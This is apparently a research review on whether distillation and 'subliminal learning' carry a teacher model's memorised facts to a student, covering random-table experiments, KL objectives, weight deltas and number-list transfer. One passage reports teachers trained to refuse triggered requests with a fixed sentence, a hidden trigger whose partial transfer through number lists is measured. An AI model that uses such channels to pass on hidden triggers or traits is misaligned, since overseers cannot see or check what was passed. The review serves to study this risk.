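A fact should be harder to pass on than the skills and rules that Dubiński and colleagues tested, because it links one particular cue to one answer. Small models can recover associations that their teacher memorised but they never saw, though so far only from the teacher's detailed answers to very similar questions. No experiment has convincingly shown a fact passing through unrelated text, partly because a weak effect would be easy to miss.

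### What accuracy can miss

Suppose that the base model's logit for the right answer is 4 below the logit for a rival answer, and that the teacher's delta raises it by 6. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the right one is

1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

where the lead is the right answer's logit minus the rival's. A student that copied 30% of the delta's effect would gain 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 logits.

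| Model | Lead of the right answer | Its probability | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −4.0 | 2% | Wrong |
| Student with a 30% copy | −2.2 | 10% | Wrong |
| Teacher | +2.0 | 88% | Right |

The odds of the right answer are six times higher in the student than in the base model. But both models would score zero on a thousand facts like this one if a researcher counted only each model's top answer.

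The same 1.8-logit gain would be easy to see in a preference, because it would raise a student's share of owl answers from 1% to almost 6%. Measuring the log-probability of the right answer would also reveal the gain on a fact.

Results from Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. Their teachers had learned to refuse triggered requests with one fixed sentence. After a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on the teacher's number lists, its average log-probability per token of that sentence rose from −4.95 to −2.81, or from roughly 0.7% to 6% per token. The student still refused at most 2.5% of triggered requests. This measurement had no control student, so training on any number lists might have produced some of the rise.

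A good test would report accuracy as well as log-probabilities. A rise in the correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million could be good evidence of copying, but the student would still almost never give that answer.

### Random tables as facts

Tang and Yang separated facts from skills with an artificial arithmetic. Each "fact" was a table that gave a random digit for every pair of digits. To combine 1234 with 5678, the model looked up 1 and 5, then 2 and 6, and so on, and wrote down the four results. The tables had no pattern, so a model could know an entry only by memorising it.

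The skill was to carry out several of these operations in the right order. With ∘ standing for a lookup, a chain and a branching tree look like this:

chain: ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d

tree: (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)

In a chain, each step uses the previous result, while in a tree, the model has to return to an earlier result after working on something else. The main tests used seven operations.

The researchers first taught a model 20 tables and how to work through chains. This model was the shared base for the teachers and students. One teacher then learned five new tables, and another learned to solve trees using only the 20 old ones. Both teachers scored close to 100% on what they had learned. The students started as fresh copies of the base and trained by on-policy distillation with reverse KL over the full vocabulary.

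The table shows averages over four models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families.

| Test | Right on the first answer | Right at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with structures absent from all training | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| One operation with a new table | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Seven-step chains using only new tables | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Students whose teacher was the base model itself scored 0.7% on the trees and 0.03% on the single operations. The skill therefore passed very well but the facts mostly didn't, although Gemma-2-2B reached 33% on single operations. The chain results add little evidence, because a model that is often wrong on one lookup will almost never get seven in a row right.

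We can also use the last column to check for hidden partial learning. If a student had given each correct digit a probability of 30%, it would have produced all four digits at least once in 32 tries about 23% of the time. The extra tries raised the score by less than 3 points, so accuracy doesn't seem to have missed much partial knowledge here, unlike in the 30% copy above.

When Qwen3-4B worked through chains of new tables, it followed the step-by-step format perfectly but got most of the lookups wrong. In one case it wrote 0135 instead of 8135. This resembles the student that learned the random network's answer format but not its function.

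### Why the training objective matters

Tang and Yang then separately varied the source of the text (student or teacher) and the direction of the KL divergence (reverse or forward). The figures are accuracies on single operations with the new tables.

| Text | Objective | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Reverse KL | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Student's | Forward KL | 54.1% | 94.1% |
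| Teacher's | Forward KL | 54.1% | 93.0% |

Forward KL restored much of the factual transfer, and who wrote the text hardly mattered. The objective made almost no difference to the transfer of the skill. Qwen3-4B scored 76.8% on unseen trees with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL.

Their explanation is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability for it. Let p and q be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the right digit, and let R be the reverse KL divergence at that position. One step of gradient descent pushes up the logit for the right digit in proportion to

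forward KL: p − q

reverse KL: q × [R + log(p/q)]

Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability close to 1, while the student gives it 0.0001 and puts almost all its probability on a wrong digit. The push is then about 1.0 with forward KL and 0.002 with reverse KL. Reverse KL hardly corrects the student because the student gives the right digit so little probability.

This is correct for a student that is confidently wrong, but I doubt it is the full explanation. According to Tang and Yang's own training curves, the remaining gap came mostly from positions where the student spread its probability over digits it couldn't tell apart. If the student gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives each wrong digit 0.0001, the push toward the correct digit is nearly the same with reverse KL (0.83) as with forward KL (0.90).

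Another possible cause is that reverse KL is very sensitive to differences between the teacher's tiny probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives one wrong digit a probability of one in ten thousand and each of the other eight a probability of one in a hundred million. For the same undecided student, reverse KL pushes up the likelier wrong digit about 40% as strongly as the right one, whereas forward KL pushes it down. I don't know whether this happened in their experiment, but it could make arbitrary facts slow to learn.

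Objectives that combine the two directions gave very different results on Qwen3-4B. ToDi, which sets the balance separately for each token in the vocabulary, reached 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on unseen trees, better than either direction alone. The entropy-aware method, which adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, reached only 13.7% on the tables. That isn't surprising, since a teacher that has memorised a table is rarely uncertain about it.

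To test real facts, the researchers collected 809 questions about events and other information from 2026, after the training cutoff of Qwen3-4B-Base. After training on the answers, the teacher answered 84.6% correctly. The student scored 11.3% before reverse-KL distillation and 9.6% after it. With a different teacher, a student's score on competition mathematics rose from 17.4% to 23.9%. This fits the results on the tables, but the mathematics gain was only 13 problems out of 201, and the factual teacher's student gained 4. Tang and Yang report no forward-KL result for the real questions, so it is unclear whether changing the objective would have been enough to transfer these facts.

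None of this is subliminal learning, because the prompts were about the facts themselves, unlike number lists, which never require the facts. Every prompt for the factual teacher's students used at least one new table. Judging by the mix of prompts, each of the 500 new entries came up about 450 times in every pass through the data.

The failure of reverse KL shouldn't count against subliminal learning of facts, because subliminal learning experiments use sampled tokens or forward KL, which give the same gradient on average. That objective is suitable for learning facts, but the teacher's text may not contain enough of a trace of them for the student to learn.

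### Do facts and skills change different weights?

Tang and Yang also compared the students' deltas. Across three models, the cosine similarity between the deltas of a student of the factual teacher and a student of the skill teacher was between 0.004 and 0.046. It was between 0.64 and 0.82 for two students of the same skill teacher trained with different KL directions.

These comparisons are between students, so they don't show how closely any student copied its teacher. The low cosines may also have little to do with the difference between facts and skills. Ilharco and colleagues found cosines near zero between ordinary image tasks, and the two groups of students here also trained on different prompts. Two students that learned different sets of facts might have deltas that are just as unrelated, but Tang and Yang don't report that comparison.

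The changes were also distributed differently across the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. The table gives the average size of the change to a layer, with ranges across training methods.

| Layers | Students of the factual teacher | Students of the skill teacher |
|---|---|---|
| First nine | 0.24–0.33 | 0.25–0.29 |
| Second nine | 0.25–0.39 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Third nine | 0.33–0.46 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Last nine | 0.46–0.65 | 0.11–0.24 |

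Factual changes were largest near the output, and skill changes were generally larger in the first half of the network. Tang and Yang think late layers retrieve facts and earlier ones organise the steps. However, the factual students changed the early layers about as much as the skill students did, so the separation is far from complete. They report this breakdown by depth for only one model and ran every experiment with a single random seed.

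Effective rank measures how many directions a weight change mainly uses, and here its maximum was 16. It averaged 2.0 to 3.9 for the factual students and 2.5 to 4.0 for the skill students. The Gemma student that got 94.1% of the single operations right had an effective rank of 3.6. So 500 arbitrary entries didn't need noticeably more directions than a skill, which counts against the idea that a low-rank copy would lose facts first because they are spread over many small directions.

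### Memorised labels the student never saw

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) provides the best evidence that students can learn a teacher's arbitrary associations from its outputs on other examples. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers to memorise random labels, then gave students the teacher's probabilities for only some of the examples. They tested the students on the remaining examples, whose labels the students could not work out from any pattern.

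In one experiment, a teacher and its students all started from pre-trained GPT-2. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 random classes. The students then learned from the teacher's probabilities for some of those sequences.

| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the sequences it never saw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
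| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would score about 0.1%. This is a little like training a student on the teacher's detailed answers about where other invented people were born, then finding that the student can also name Ilse Tarnow's birthplace.

A linear classifier shows how a student can learn labels that were missing from its training data. Suppose a teacher has 1,600 weights w and produces the logit w·x for an example x. Such a model can memorise close to 3,200 random yes-or-no labels, and suppose this one has memorised 2,400. A student trained on the exact logits for 80% of the examples has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknown weights. It can solve them for the teacher's weights and use those to compute the other 480 labels. In the experiments with linear classifiers, students reached 99% accuracy on unseen labels almost as soon as they had more equations than weights. With fewer equations, they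 did better than chance but recovered the labels only partly.

This is the same projection as in the linear theory, but here the outputs reveal all of the teacher's weights. In subliminal learning, the outputs may contain almost no information about the fact.

Behrens and Zdeborová also checked that students weren't simply learning a general skill. They trained small transformers as teachers on addition modulo 113, in which the sum wraps round to zero at 113. They stopped training some of the teachers after these had memorised their 3,830 training pairs but before they had learned to add. Students did better on unseen pairs that their teacher had memorised than on pairs it had never learned. With enough of the teacher's examples, they got all the unseen memorised pairs right but still couldn't add in general.

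The leakage depended on several conditions. One was the temperature τ used to turn the teacher's logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the top class, so the student learns little beyond the label. At a moderately high temperature, such as 10 or 20, the differences between the other classes become visible. An extremely high temperature removes this information by making all the probabilities equal. Students learned from the addition teachers at a temperature of τ = 10, but at τ = 0.1 their results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

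Students also needed the probabilities the teacher gave to less likely classes. When Behrens and Zdeborová removed every training example of a class but kept its entries in the other examples' probabilities, students could still do better than chance on that class. Students did much worse when those entries were removed or when the smallest probabilities were set to zero. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the teacher's top few probabilities could prevent this kind of leakage. That would apply to the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, who kept 32 tokens per position, although the random-network result shows that 32 can be enough to pass on some new information.

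The amount of data also mattered. For networks with one hidden layer, giving the teacher more to memorise sometimes made students worse, until they had enough data to match the teacher's whole function. Their accuracy then jumped to 100%, which never happened with the GPT-2 students.

Later papers have cited these results without extending them to unrelated outputs. Zhao and Zhong mention them as an example of hidden transmission but study traits that come from prompts, and Tang and Yang use prompts that ask for the facts. In Behrens and Zdeborová's own experiments, the student's training examples had the same form as its test examples, and the labels came from the same set. A memorised sequence of numbers probably affects the teacher's output for another such sequence much more than Tarnow's birthplace affects a list of numbers.

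### Tests with unrelated outputs

A direct test would be to train a teacher on invented facts, train a student with the same base only on teacher outputs unrelated to those facts, and then ask the student about the facts. As of October 2026, no such experiment seems to have been published.

Mansurov and colleagues came closest to showing that facts can pass this way, using teachers that had learned the answers to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Students trained on 3,000 number lists from these teachers, and their accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points. The researchers conclude that knowledge of the benchmark passed through the numbers. This evidence is weak because the test had only 198 questions, each result came from one training run, and the students started at 24% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Only the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B,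 was compared with a control whose teacher had not learned GPQA, and it scored 1.5 points higher, a difference of three questions. Students given the teacher's probabilities for the same lists gained less on average than students given only the sampled numbers, but we would expect them to gain more if the lists conveyed facts.

Their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, suggest another explanation. The teacher trained on different questions from the ones in the test, so it couldn't pass on memorised answers. Yet Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on the teacher's number lists, compared with 47.4% for the control. Both sets of teachers had practised answering with a single letter, so students may have become better at choosing between lettered options. If number lists can raise a score by 9 points without passing on any tested answer, a gain of three questions on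 GPQA is almost no evidence that students learned facts from the teacher.

Dubiński and colleagues provide stronger evidence that unrelated text can carry something new, since their students partly learned a random function and a rule about when to answer in French. But the function and the rule each apply to a whole class of inputs, so many different examples can contribute to the same weight change, whereas each isolated fact needs its own.

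A better experiment would use two teachers that learned the same invented names and the same cities in different pairings. One might learn that Tarnow was born in Riga, and the other that she was born in Oslo. Each student could then be scored by

average of [log p(city its own teacher learned) − log p(city the other teacher learned)]

over all the names. A general leaning towards Riga, or towards naming cities at all, would cancel out if each city appeared equally often in both pairings. Comparing the two students' scores would also remove any preference the base already had for one pairing.

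This could detect a very weak copy, even one that might not change accuracy. If the student's lead for the right city rose by an average of only 0.1 logits, with a standard deviation of about 1 across names, 1,000 independent facts would measure that rise with a standard error of about 0.03. It would also help to give both teachers a preference for owls. If the preference passed to the student and the facts didn't, the researchers would know that the number lists had carried something from the teacher.
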